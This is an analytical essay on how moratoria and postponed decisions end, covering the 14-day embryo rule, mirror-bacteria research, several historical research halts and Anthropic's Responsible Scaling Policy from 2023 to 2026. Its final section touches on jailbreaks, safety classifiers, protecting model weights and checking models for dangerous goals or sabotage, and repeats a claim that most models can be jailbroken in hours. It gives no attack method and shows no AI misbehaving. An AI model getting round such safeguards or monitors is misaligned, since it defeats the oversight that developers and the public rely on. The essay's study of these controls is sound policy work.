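Warnock also had a practical reason for choosing a number. She admitted that the exact day was arbitrary, though not "in the sense that we drew it out of a hat". BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". An inspector can tell from the records alone that a laboratory has kept an embryo too long. The 14-day limit is a good barrier by Devaraj and colleagues' standard, although people who oppose all embryo research would put it at fertilisation.

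Parliament adopted the limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Research must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2025) explains that the count starts when the process of creating the embryo begins. Parliament amended the Act in 2008 but kept the limit, which many other countries have copied.

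### From no cost to some cost

For a long time the rule barely restricted researchers, because they could keep embryos alive for only a few days. In 2016 two teams, one in Cambridge and one at Rockefeller University in New York, reported growing embryos to about day 13. Both stopped to stay within the limit.

The Act is 36 years old, but for the first 26 of those years nobody could do what it forbade. Only the last ten years are evidence of whether the limit can hold once someone has the means and a reason to break it.

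Proposals to change the 14-day rule came quickly. The ethicists Appleby and Bredenoord (2018) called it a "shining example" of science policy in *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?*, while asking whether to double the limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines laboratories in many countries follow, removed embryo culture beyond 14 days from its list of forbidden work. It set no new limit, but called for public discussion in each country and said that specialist reviewers could consider individual projects where the public broadly supported the research and the law allowed it.

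The Dutch government's scientific advisers proposed a limit of 28 days, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Health Council of the Netherlands recommends doubling the 14-day limit*. The HFEA has recommended the same limit for Britain, as its chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced at a conference in 2024 (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British ethics body, recommended a maximum of 30 days after a long review. Under its proposal, scientists who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a time limit for each project, and the HFEA would make that limit an enforceable condition of the licence.

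The limit in British law is still 14 days, and only Parliament can change it. When the HFEA made its recommendation, the government had announced no plan to revise the law, according to Briefly's *Human embryo research*, a summary of an article in *Nature*. The Dutch limit is also set by law, so the advisers' report could not change it by itself.

The stem-cell society relaxed its guideline five years after the experiments of 2016, while the British statute is still in force after ten, although both limits were set equally early. The society could rewrite its own guideline, but British scientists who want a longer limit have to persuade Parliament, and if Parliament does nothing, the old limit stays. This default probably does more to keep an early limit in place than its age does.

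### Whether the limit moved because it began to bind

Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that scientists accepted the rule while it had almost no effect on them, and began calling for an extension when it seemed feasible to go further. That timing makes her suspect that the rule was always "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept" rather than a moral constraint.

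Supporters of a longer limit have unintentionally given her some evidence. Sarah Norcross, director of the Progress Educational Trust, a fertility and genetics charity, says the limit discourages researchers from planning projects that even come close to 14 days. If Norcross is right, the rule was already restricting scientists before their embryos reached day 14.

But the timing also fits a more favourable reading. There was little reason to review the limit before anyone could reach it, and in 1990 nobody could have said in any detail what scientists would learn from studying embryos after day 14. Researchers now hope to study miscarriage, failed IVF and conditions that begin while the organs are forming. On this view, Parliament set a cautious limit, scientists obeyed it, and public bodies reopened the question when they had a practical reason to.

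The Nuffield Council's review supports this reading in some respects. The council had been working on the question since early 2025. Its briefing *NCOB Background briefing 14 day rule Ethical considerations* draws on a workshop about the ethics of keeping or altering the limit, so the organisers did at least discuss leaving it alone. The council also held a citizens' summit of about 110 people. Norah Fogarty, an embryo researcher at King's College London, welcomed the summit because she thinks the limit is an ethical question for society and not a scientific one. Participants wanted a clear legal limit, research that would benefit the public and continued oversight, and the council built its safeguards around those wishes.

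The wider public's view is harder to determine. The campaign group Right To Life UK complains that respondents to the HFEA's own consultation overwhelmingly opposed a change and that the HFEA ignored them. But people choose whether to answer a consultation, so the result may mostly show which side organised better. A citizens' summit avoids that problem by recruiting its participants, but someone then has to teach them about the subject. Smajdor objects that they heard about the benefits from scientists, who stand to gain most directly from an extension and whose earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. The residents' review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had the same weakness.

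The reasons for the change are better evidence than its timing. The case for extension depends on what scientists can now do and what they hope to learn, not on a discovery that the primitive streak matters less than Warnock's committee thought. Neither should make a difference if the limit rested only on the embryo's moral status. But the committee weighed that status against benefits from the start, so a larger expected benefit could reasonably shift the balance.

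The choice of a new limit raises a similar doubt. The *Nature* article proposed a visible marker for the 28-day limit, the closure of the neural tube, which later becomes the brain and spinal cord. Researchers would stop before neurons and sensation arise. The Nuffield Council's 30 days would go slightly past that stopping point to give them more scope to study the closure. The two extra days may not matter morally, but they suggest that the usefulness of the research is influencing where the limit is set.

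If Parliament extends the 14-day rule, it will do so openly, but after the old threshold came within reach and without new evidence about a risk. By the test applied to the other cases, that would count as redefinition. The label is a little harsh, because the test is meant for dangers and the rule is mainly a moral compromise. It would also be better than most redefinitions, since elected representatives would have to vote for it.

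The early limit also does not cover the embryo-like structures that scientists can now make from stem cells, which the drafters of the 1990 Act could not have foreseen. Researchers may therefore be able to use these models to study some of the questions that the 14-day rule stops them from studying in real embryos. In *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson reported that the authority's board would discuss whether to regulate the models. He thought that any new law need not treat them in the same way as real embryos.

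### The call not to make mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and use right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both, along with its other main molecules. Scientists worry that predators and immune systems would fail to recognise or control it, so it could multiply unchecked and devastate ecosystems.

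In December 2024, 38 scientists (the count given in CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* that "mirror bacteria and other mirror organisms should not be created" without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Some of the signatories said in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they normally want as few limits as possible on scientific curiosity and did not call for bans "often or lightly".

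Scientists could not make a mirror bacterium in 2024 and still cannot. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) suggests that it might become possible in 10 to 30 years. Britain had roughly that long between passing its embryo law and the experiments of 2016, although mirror bacteria could become possible much sooner.

Agreement was probably easier because mirror life was still far off and nobody had a mirror cell to give up. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, said in 2025 that nearly everyone thought creating mirror life was "a very, very bad idea" (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). This looks like the consensus on the 14-day rule in 1990, when scientists gave up something they could not yet do.

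The signatories allowed for new evidence, so their call defers the decision, with "stop" as the default. They wanted more research on the risks but did not appoint anyone to decide when the evidence was reassuring enough.

### Where to draw the line

The call also barely covers the steps that come before a mirror bacterium. Devaraj and colleagues, two of whom had been part of the consortium that prepared the call, regard this as its main weakness. They agree that nobody should make mirror bacteria. But one reader could take the call to permit all preparatory research until the last step was almost trivial, while another could take it to forbid anything that might someday help, including a great deal of ordinary biochemistry. The signatories expected a ban to have "minimal impact on beneficial research", but that depends entirely on which reading people adopt.

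Devaraj and colleagues propose five points where scientists and the public could stop and reconsider. Two involve the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins.

| Possible line | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Making an ordinary ribosome from scratch | Stops the work very early | Also stops useful research that has nothing to do with mirror life |
| Making a mirror ribosome | Everyone could tell that someone had crossed it, and it would interfere less with other research | Gives up possible benefits, such as longer-lasting drugs |
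| Enclosing mirror components in a wall or membrane | Clear, and people would not call anything a cell before this point | Very close to a mirror cell |
| Allowing only cells that cannot reproduce | Easy for the public to understand | Scientists would have little reason to go this far if they had to stop here |
| Allowing only cells that cannot live outside tightly controlled conditions | Aims directly at the feared harm | Mirror bacteria would already exist |

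They decline to campaign for any of these limits, but they suggest that making a mirror ribosome could be the step to forbid for now. They worry more about the later limits, because by the time anyone was ready to enclose mirror components, scientists or companies might have invested too much to stop. Collingridge made the same complaint about technology in general. They also consider a rule that would let people make fully capable mirror bacteria but not release them, and think it would do little to restrain someone reckless or careless.

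Warnock's committee had an easier choice because day 14 was far beyond what anyone could do in 1984, so it could set a clear limit without stopping existing research. With mirror life, early limits would restrict work that some chemists already want to do for other reasons, while limits that would restrict little research come too late to be safe. That may explain why the signatories found it easier to agree on the final step than on the earlier ones.

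### Policy since the warning

British officials held an expert roundtable on the problem within weeks, in January 2025, and published its conclusions that June as a science advice note, *Mirror life* (2025). The experts wanted regulators to distinguish mirror components, such as individual proteins, from mirror cells or anything else able to reproduce itself. They feared that a ban on everything called "mirror life" would end promising work on medicines and materials. Their distinction protects harmless chemistry, but the hardest decisions concern the steps between a single molecule and a cell that reproduces. The note does not commit the government to anything.

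The U.S. National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) included a hypothetical mirror microbe for capturing carbon dioxide among its eight case studies. The committee concluded that existing rules are not yet designed for the questions such an organism would raise, including how to detect or control it. It also thought that policy discussion may need to start before the technology is feasible. On governance, it mainly proposed a national biotechnology strategy, led by the White House science office, and a working group to coordinate the many agencies involved. Neither proposal sets a limit on mirror life, though they might eventually help someone set one.

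The federal research policy of July 2026 comes closest to a prohibition, because it bans funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The ban does not list the earlier steps toward making one. Officials could refuse to fund work on a mirror ribosome if they saw a "substantial risk" that it would produce a mirror organism, and could send less clear cases to the new review body. Its members may therefore have to decide, for each grant application, where to draw the line that the *Science* signatories left out.

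Private laboratories could still pay for such work themselves. According to the *Science* news report carried by Huxiu, no government has passed a law against mirror-life research, and some scientists think a ban is premature.

Research on ordinary synthetic cells is advancing. In 2025 Devaraj and colleagues wrote that nobody could build even a normal bacterium from synthetic parts. Frueh reports in *The Risks and Benefits of Synthetic Cells* that by July 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota had announced simple cells that feed, grow and reproduce. These are neither mirror cells nor full bacteria, but they make it less safe to assume that governments have decades to choose a stopping point.

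Britain's decision on embryos counts as *taken*, because Parliament set the limit in 1990 and it still applies. Mirror life has no outcome yet. Leading scientists have rejected the last step and one government has stopped funding it, but which earlier steps to allow is still undecided. If chemists make a mirror ribosome before anyone has ruled on it, the line that Devaraj and colleagues thought most workable will already have been crossed, leaving only the weak ones.

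## Other moratoria and how they ended

Britain's 14-day limit stays in force unless Parliament acts. Several less famous halts have also outlasted the plans for ending them, in one case because the body that could have granted exceptions had closed. The widest collection of cases is Herzog and Parson's 2016 survey of twelve moratoria, compiled to inform the debate on geoengineering.

### How the survey chose its cases

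Herzog and Parson considered only moratoria enacted since about 1950 that clearly suspended a well-defined activity and that at least some supporters meant to be temporary or conditional. Of the twelve cases, seven come from diplomacy and five concern biology, including recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research.

Herzog and Parson sort moratoria by purpose. A risk-management moratorium gives people time to study a danger and learn to control it. A principled-conflict moratorium is a partial victory for people who think an activity is wrong and would have preferred a ban. A bargaining moratorium stops negotiators from doing something tempting that could wreck a deal. Many real moratoria combine these purposes. They conclude that a moratorium provides time but cannot resolve a conflict by itself, and that the result depends mostly on the research, politics or negotiation that follows.

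Two moratoria used in bargaining had similar deadlines but very different results. In 2000 the United States and Mexico agreed not to drill near a new boundary in the Gulf of Mexico for ten years, because Mexico feared that American companies would drain shared oilfields from their side. Both governments wanted to drill eventually, so they had a reason to finish negotiating. They extended the halt to 2014, but in 2012 they signed a treaty on developing the oil together, and the halt ended. In 1994, members of the world trade system suspended a type of complaint about intellectual property for five years. They have repeatedly extended that suspension with little discussion, because it suits most of them.

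### A commission with four months to report

The 1974 moratorium on fetal research began after press reports that NIH was supporting some research on fetuses. The reports led to street protests in Washington. Congress gave the national commission four months to make the recommendations that would end the ban. According to the commission's executive director, many opponents of the research expected "a whitewash of science", while many scientists feared that the commission would end valuable work.

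The commission began by listing the research that was under way. According to Cook-Deegan, this helped turn an ideological argument into a search for common ground. The members agreed that researchers must treat a fetus intended for abortion the same way as one intended for birth. They would allow research that was meant to benefit the fetus or posed minimal risk. The health department issued regulations in 1975 and lifted the moratorium.

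The law's design probably helped. Congress had named the body and set a deadline. Its ban applied only until the commission reported, so nobody could prolong that ban by ignoring the report.

In 1985, Congress halted much fetal research again and created its own bioethics committee. The committee operated for only eight months and never began its assigned work, which included reviewing the "minimal risk" standard. It lost its funding in 1989 without issuing a report, and the halt continued until 1993. Herzog and Parson call the 1985 law a prohibition, and in practice it became one.

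A moratorium may continue even after an expert panel has reported. In March 1988 a senior health official suspended federal funding for transplants of fetal tissue from abortions, which researchers hoped would treat Parkinson's disease. He asked an expert panel ten questions, and the panel supported the research. But the health secretary rejected its advice in November 1989, according to a 1993 memorandum by President Clinton, reprinted by CustomsMobile.

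Clinton ended the halt two days after taking office. Later that year, the *National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act* gave the panel's 1988 report the status of a standing ethical approval for this type of research. The secretary and the president reached opposite decisions from the same report, so the change of government explains the result better than new evidence does.

### The ethics board that disappeared

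Research on in-vitro fertilisation (IVF) also had a named body to judge it, but no deadline. The US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare could not fund IVF research until its Ethics Advisory Board had acted, according to the board's report on IVF. In 1979 the board accepted IVF research in principle. It closed the next year without approving any applications, according to the Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health policy.

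The board had also recommended changes to the regulations, but the health secretary never adopted them. Inaction was enough to keep IVF research from getting federal money. The presidential commission that received the board's budget could not approve individual projects. Cook-Deegan writes that another health secretary, Otis Bowen, intended to create a new board in the late 1980s but left office just before he was to sign its charter.

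The default of "stop" applied only to federal money, so IVF research continued with private funding. The Congressional Research Service describes privately funded work at more than 300 clinics, much of it aimed at making IVF more efficient. In 1988 Congress's technology assessment office warned that the government had lost its most direct means of preventing unacceptable practices in the field.

Sources disagree about when this halt ended. The Congressional Research Service says a 1993 law ended it, whereas the Guttmacher Institute describes it as still in effect at the time of writing. They disagree partly about what counts as an ending. Congress removed the need for the board's approval in 1993, and applications began to arrive that summer. But BioWorld reported that NIH was reluctant to fund them without guidelines and so set up another panel.

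That panel reported in 1994. Hours after NIH's advisory committee endorsed the panel's recommendations, Clinton rejected one of them by refusing to fund the creation of embryos for research. Congress then barred federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos, starting with the 1996 budget. Elected officials had therefore imposed a broader restriction soon after one obstacle was removed in 1993.

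### The chimera pause that never officially ended

In September 2015 NIH stopped funding research that puts human pluripotent cells, which can develop into any tissue, into very early animal embryos. Scientists hoped to grow human organs in animals for transplant. Officials worried that the cells might spread to other organs and perhaps alter the animal's mind. NIH (2015) set no deadline and said the policy would last "until NIH issues a subsequent policy notification". It also explained how applicants could revise their proposals after that notification, so officials seem to have expected to decide fairly soon.

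NIH held a workshop in November 2015 and published a proposal the following August, which it introduced in *Next Steps on Research Using Animal Embryos Containing Human Cells* (2016). An internal committee would consider the most sensitive projects, including likely changes to an animal's cognition, behaviour or appearance. NIH's existing officials would still decide what to fund. The proposal would also have tightened the rules on primate embryos and on breeding animals that might carry human eggs or sperm.

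Some readers could easily have thought the pause was over. MIT Technology Review's *NIH Plans to Lift Funding Ban on Human-Animal Hybrids* (2016) correctly described a plan, and Progress Educational Trust's *NIH to lift moratorium on human–animal chimera research* explained that a one-month consultation had begun. But Editage's headline, *NIH reverses ban on human-animal chimera research*, announced a reversal that had not happened.

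NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions on Chimera Proposal* (2017) reported that the agency had received more than 21,000 comments, was still developing a final policy, and would keep the moratorium until it announced one. As of June 2026, NIH's *Stem Cell and Developmental Biology Policy*, the agency's page of current rules, still listed the 2015 notice among its prohibitions. The proposal therefore seems never to have become final.

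Unlike the IVF board, the body responsible for this decision still exists, and it had done most of the work. The number of comments suggests that any final policy would have been controversial, and a new president took office five months after the proposal. There may also have been little pressure to finish because, according to the Progress Educational Trust, NIH had received no applications for the organ-growing research when it imposed the pause.

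### Temporary halts that lasted

The whaling moratorium had a date and a scientific test. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catches to zero from 1986, and to reconsider after its scientists reported in 1990 on how many whales could safely be caught. The scientists found that some populations could sustain limited hunting. But the members refused to lift the moratorium until they had new procedures to ensure that whalers obeyed the limits, and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned.

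The case for the extra condition was reasonable, since a safe catch limit is useless if nobody enforces it. But many members also objected to whaling on principle, however many whales there were. Changing a catch limit takes a three-quarters majority, so a little over a quarter of the voting members can keep the halt in place. It was still in force when Herzog and Parson wrote in 2016, although Norway, Iceland and Japan had found ways to continue whaling on a smaller scale.

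A voluntary pause on dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea became a formal ban. In 1983 the members of a treaty on marine pollution agreed to pause dumping until experts reported in 1985. The experts reached no conclusion about the risk. The members then extended the pause indefinitely and gave a new panel until 1993 to consider politics, law, economics and social effects as well as science.

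After six years' work, the new panel found no evidence of significant harm, but member countries voted to ban the dumping anyway, with five abstaining and none opposed. Political pressure had influenced them more than the science had. Britain, for example, gave up its plan to keep dumping when its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste. Dumping had never fully stopped during the voluntary halt. The Soviet Union had continued in secret, and in October 1993 Russia openly dumped hundreds of tons of waste in the Sea of Japan.

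Both decisions count as redefined under the test applied to the other cases, because the members changed the terms after the first scientific assessment arrived, without new evidence of greater danger. The change kept an activity stopped in both cases, whereas people usually complain that scientists or companies redefine a question so they can carry on.

### Nuclear tests and human cloning

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated, but testing resumed in 1961 after tensions rose and France, which had not joined the halt, tested its first bomb. In 1992 Congress stopped American tests until at least July 1993 and set conditions for the president to resume them. President Clinton instead extended the halt until a comprehensive test-ban treaty could take effect. By 2016 it still had not, because eight of the 44 countries that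 must ratify it had not done so, but nearly all the nuclear powers had kept to their own halts.

Within days of the news about Dolly, the cloned sheep, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to consider the ethical and legal questions. The commission recommended a law that would ban human cloning for three to five years. Members of Congress introduced many bills over the following years, but none became law, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*.

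Most people in the debate opposed making cloned babies, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. Drug companies, medical groups and researchers helped defeat a 1998 bill that would have made both a crime. Later, all 17 members of the President's Council on Bioethics who gave a position favoured banning cloning to produce children. On cloning for research, seven would have permitted it with regulation, seven would have banned it and three wanted a moratorium.

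The 1997 funding ban remains in place. The Food and Drug Administration has claimed authority over human cloning since 1998, though Congress never settled the matter. A few people outside mainstream science said they were trying to clone a baby, but Greely, writing for Stanford Law School, saw no good reason to believe any had succeeded.

### What the endings have in common

| Halt | Who was to decide | Deadline | Default | How it ended |
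|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal research, 1974 | National commission, then the health department | Four months for the report | No federal funding | *Taken*: regulations in 1975 |
| IVF research, 1975 | Ethics board and health secretary | None | No federal funding | *Lapsed*: board closed in 1980, requirement removed in 1993 |
| Commercial whaling, 1982 | Whaling commission | 1990 | No commercial catch | *Redefined*: new condition, halt still in force in 2016 |
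| Ocean dumping, 1983 | Treaty members | 1985, then 1993 | No dumping, by voluntary agreement | *Redefined*: banned in 1993 |
| Fetal tissue transplants, 1988 | Health secretary | None | No federal funding | *Taken*: refused in 1989, reversed in 1993 |
| US nuclear tests, 1992 | President | July 1993 | No tests | *Redefined*: extended until a treaty takes effect |
| Human cloning, 1997 | Congress, advised by a commission | Ninety days for the report | No federal funding | *Lapsed*: no federal law |
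| Human-animal chimeras, 2015 | NIH | None | No federal funding | *Lapsed*: no final policy by June 2026 |

The advisers in these eight cases nearly always gave their advice. Decisions usually stalled later, when someone with authority had to act on it. Those who had a deadline, as with whaling, dumping and nuclear tests, did act, but by changing the terms of the halt. The three lapsed cases had no deadline for the final decision.

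A moratorium can end without a deadline, however. In 1999 twelve European governments blocked approvals of new genetically modified crops until the European Union adopted stricter rules. They set no date, but the EU adopted the rules in 2001 and 2003, and approvals resumed in 2004. Large farming companies and exporting countries wanted that market open, whereas hardly anyone seems to have pressed NIH about chimeras. A halt may be more likely to end if someone influential loses money while it lasts.

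Three of the eight postponed decisions lapsed, or 38 per cent, but eight cases are far too few to show how often this happens. Even if they were a random sample of independent cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 76 per cent. They are neither random nor independent, and five involve the same American health department, with the politics of abortion affecting at least three of those. The disputes over fetuses and embryos from 1974 to 1996 could also count as one long case or half a dozen short ones, which would change the total.

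In all eight, the default was also to stop. They offer some evidence about how halts end or persist, but almost none about whether anyone would intervene in time if work were allowed to continue until it reached a threshold.

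## AI companies' capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

The halts on fetal research, whaling and chimeras kept work stopped until somebody agreed to restart it. AI companies have chosen the opposite default and promise to stop only if a model becomes too dangerous for their existing safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, that eleven other companies had published similar policies by early 2026.

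### How the policy worked

The policy paired each dangerous capability with tests for it, the safeguards it would require, and a pause if those safeguards were missing. One such capability was significantly helping someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The safeguards for it, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), had to stop users from getting this help from the model and stop criminals from stealing its weights, the numbers that training produces.

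In the original text of its policy, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with its own safety procedures. Scaling means training larger and more capable models.

Anthropic planned to test its models every three months, or whenever their effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. It also wanted a sixfold margin, so that the tests would give warning well before a model reached the threshold. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of changes that it fell short in the first year. It ran one round of tests three days late, ran some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin.

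In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the three-month interval and dropped the fixed margin and the preset tests. Its staff instead had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. This made the rules less exact but put the burden of proof on the company, which mattered in 2025.

Anthropic's promise to pause always included an exception. Williams and Freund trace it to a footnote in the 2023 version, which covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 exception was much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

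### The ASL-3 decision of May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. Holden Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months after the release, following work that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky had argued for if-then commitments in his 2024 primer, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy.

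Anthropic acted without waiting for proof of danger, which is how a safety margin should work. The burden of proof it had accepted in 2024 gave it a reason to act when it was unsure.

Karnofsky gives no total cost, but he describes a lot of work. Researchers built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content. Engineers had to fit them into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure that partner companies ran the same filters. The security team concentrated on limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that a thief could not quickly copy the model weights. Karnofsky worries that this took effort away from more ordinary security.

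He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but he believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) without something like the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that someone could still jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours of work, which he considered a small delay for anyone serious about building a weapon. Habryka added that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

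Anthropic also narrowed one of the requirements, the ASL-3 security standard, on 14 May, eight days before the release. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. It now excluded every sophisticated insider and every insider working for a state. Anthropic explained that a weapons disaster was more likely to come from many users getting past the safeguards than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model.

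That may be right, but it was an argument about which risks matter, and Anthropic cited no new evidence for it. Karnofsky's account suggests that feasibility mattered too. Some people at the company had thought the target included protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, a level of protection he considers unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic made the change publicly, but when the model must have been nearly ready.

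Two months earlier, Anthropic had also dropped a promise to work out the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It could therefore activate ASL-3 without first deciding how to tell when it would need ASL-4.

The decision on misuse at this weapons threshold counts as *taken*, because Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards it had promised for models it could not show to be safe. The decision on security counts as *redefined*, because the company narrowed its security commitment just before it came into force, without new evidence about the risk.

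### Version 3.0

In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still promised not to build or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced that version with version 3.0 and removed that language.

For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do in one column, and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. Earlier versions combined the two. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following [the industry-wide recommendations] unilaterally."

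The two columns differ little for weapons that already exist, where Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. They differ much more for AI that can automate research. The recommendation there is that a developer make a strong argument that nobody could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, including teams backed by the most capable states and malicious employees up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to start ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, examine its models for dangerous goals, and improve its methods of finding jailbreaks. A company could do all of this and still be unable to make the recommended argument.

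Anthropic added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It would publish a Risk Report every three to six months, giving its view of the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally, and explaining why the benefits justified going ahead. The Roadmap would set out goals with dates, which Anthropic describes as public goals and not "hard commitments". If the company justified a decision mainly by pointing to risks that rivals were already creating, its board and a separate oversight trust would have to approve it.

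Anthropic also changed the definition of automated research, and rewrote it again in later versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The July 2026 version contains the most recent wording.

| Date | Threshold | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, lower | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | A case showing that it had reduced the risk from models with dangerous goals to an acceptable level |
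| March 2025, higher | "the ability to cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Stronger safeguards, never fully defined, or a pause |
| February 2026 | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | The company plan and Risk Reports |
| July 2026 | Models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress that plausibly owes a lot to AI | The company plan and Risk Reports |

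On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. It had already chosen to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which was some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, but it no longer had to show that the risk was acceptable.

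At the time, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and takes significant responsibility for it. His argument most relevant to postponed decisions is about incentives. The old policy would have required Anthropic to slow down or stop if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the capability or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure before Anthropic made one.

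Karnofsky also thought the higher requirements were out of reach. Staff generally understood them to mean protecting the weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the thresholds for these requirements within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that level of security in time without a pause that might last for years. He argues that goals like this give people little idea of what to do next. The ASL-3 work had gone better because its target was ambitious but achievable.

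Karnofsky doubts that anyone would heed the warning a pause would give. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. The weapons threshold had been in that zone since May 2025. If Anthropic paused alone in that zone, he expects people would think it was raising a false alarm and rivals would take advantage. He does not rule out a unilateral pause in other circumstances, but he doesn't trust anyone to define those circumstances in advance.

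The grey zone is a serious problem for if-then commitments, because they depend on a test result that people accept as a reason to stop. In his 2024 primer, Karnofsky hoped that people who disagreed about the danger could agree on what to do if it appeared. By 2026 he thought they might disagree about whether it had appeared.

The incentive argument has merit, but it does not show that the new policy leads to better decisions. In the worked example, q was the chance that someone makes the correct decision when the threshold arrives. Here, someone has to declare the threshold crossed, and the company then has to take the right action. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old policy gave a 30 per cent chance of a declaration and an 80 per cent chance that a declaration would lead to the right action. Then q is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If dropping the pause raises the chance of a declaration to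 90 per cent but cuts the chance that it leads to the right action to 20 per cent, q falls to 0.18, so the company is less likely to act correctly even though it is more honest about the danger.

Karnofsky would probably reply that the second figure was never as high as 80 per cent. He does not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

### The dispute over a broken promise

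Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, disliked the new version at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, which would put it behind its rivals. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to play down the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly, which they think was the best option.

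Williams and Freund still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits the danger and defends the release will alarm people less than a pause would. Anthropic also writes its own goals and decides whether it has met them. Williams and Freund worry, too, that other companies will weaken their promises without adding the new reports.

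Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts that it was better to abandon the promise in advance than when the company had to keep it. But he argues that Anthropic broke a promise people had relied on, and should lose trust as a result. He quotes an earlier exchange where Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Habryka reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast.

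Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always said so. He concedes that people could easily think the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objects that Anthropic benefited for more than two years from a promise it was unlikely to keep.

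Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They expected investors to insist on it. Critics of deferral had predicted that rivalry would erode promises to stop, and Anthropic's own explanation was competition. It wrote in the policy that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace, but it acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

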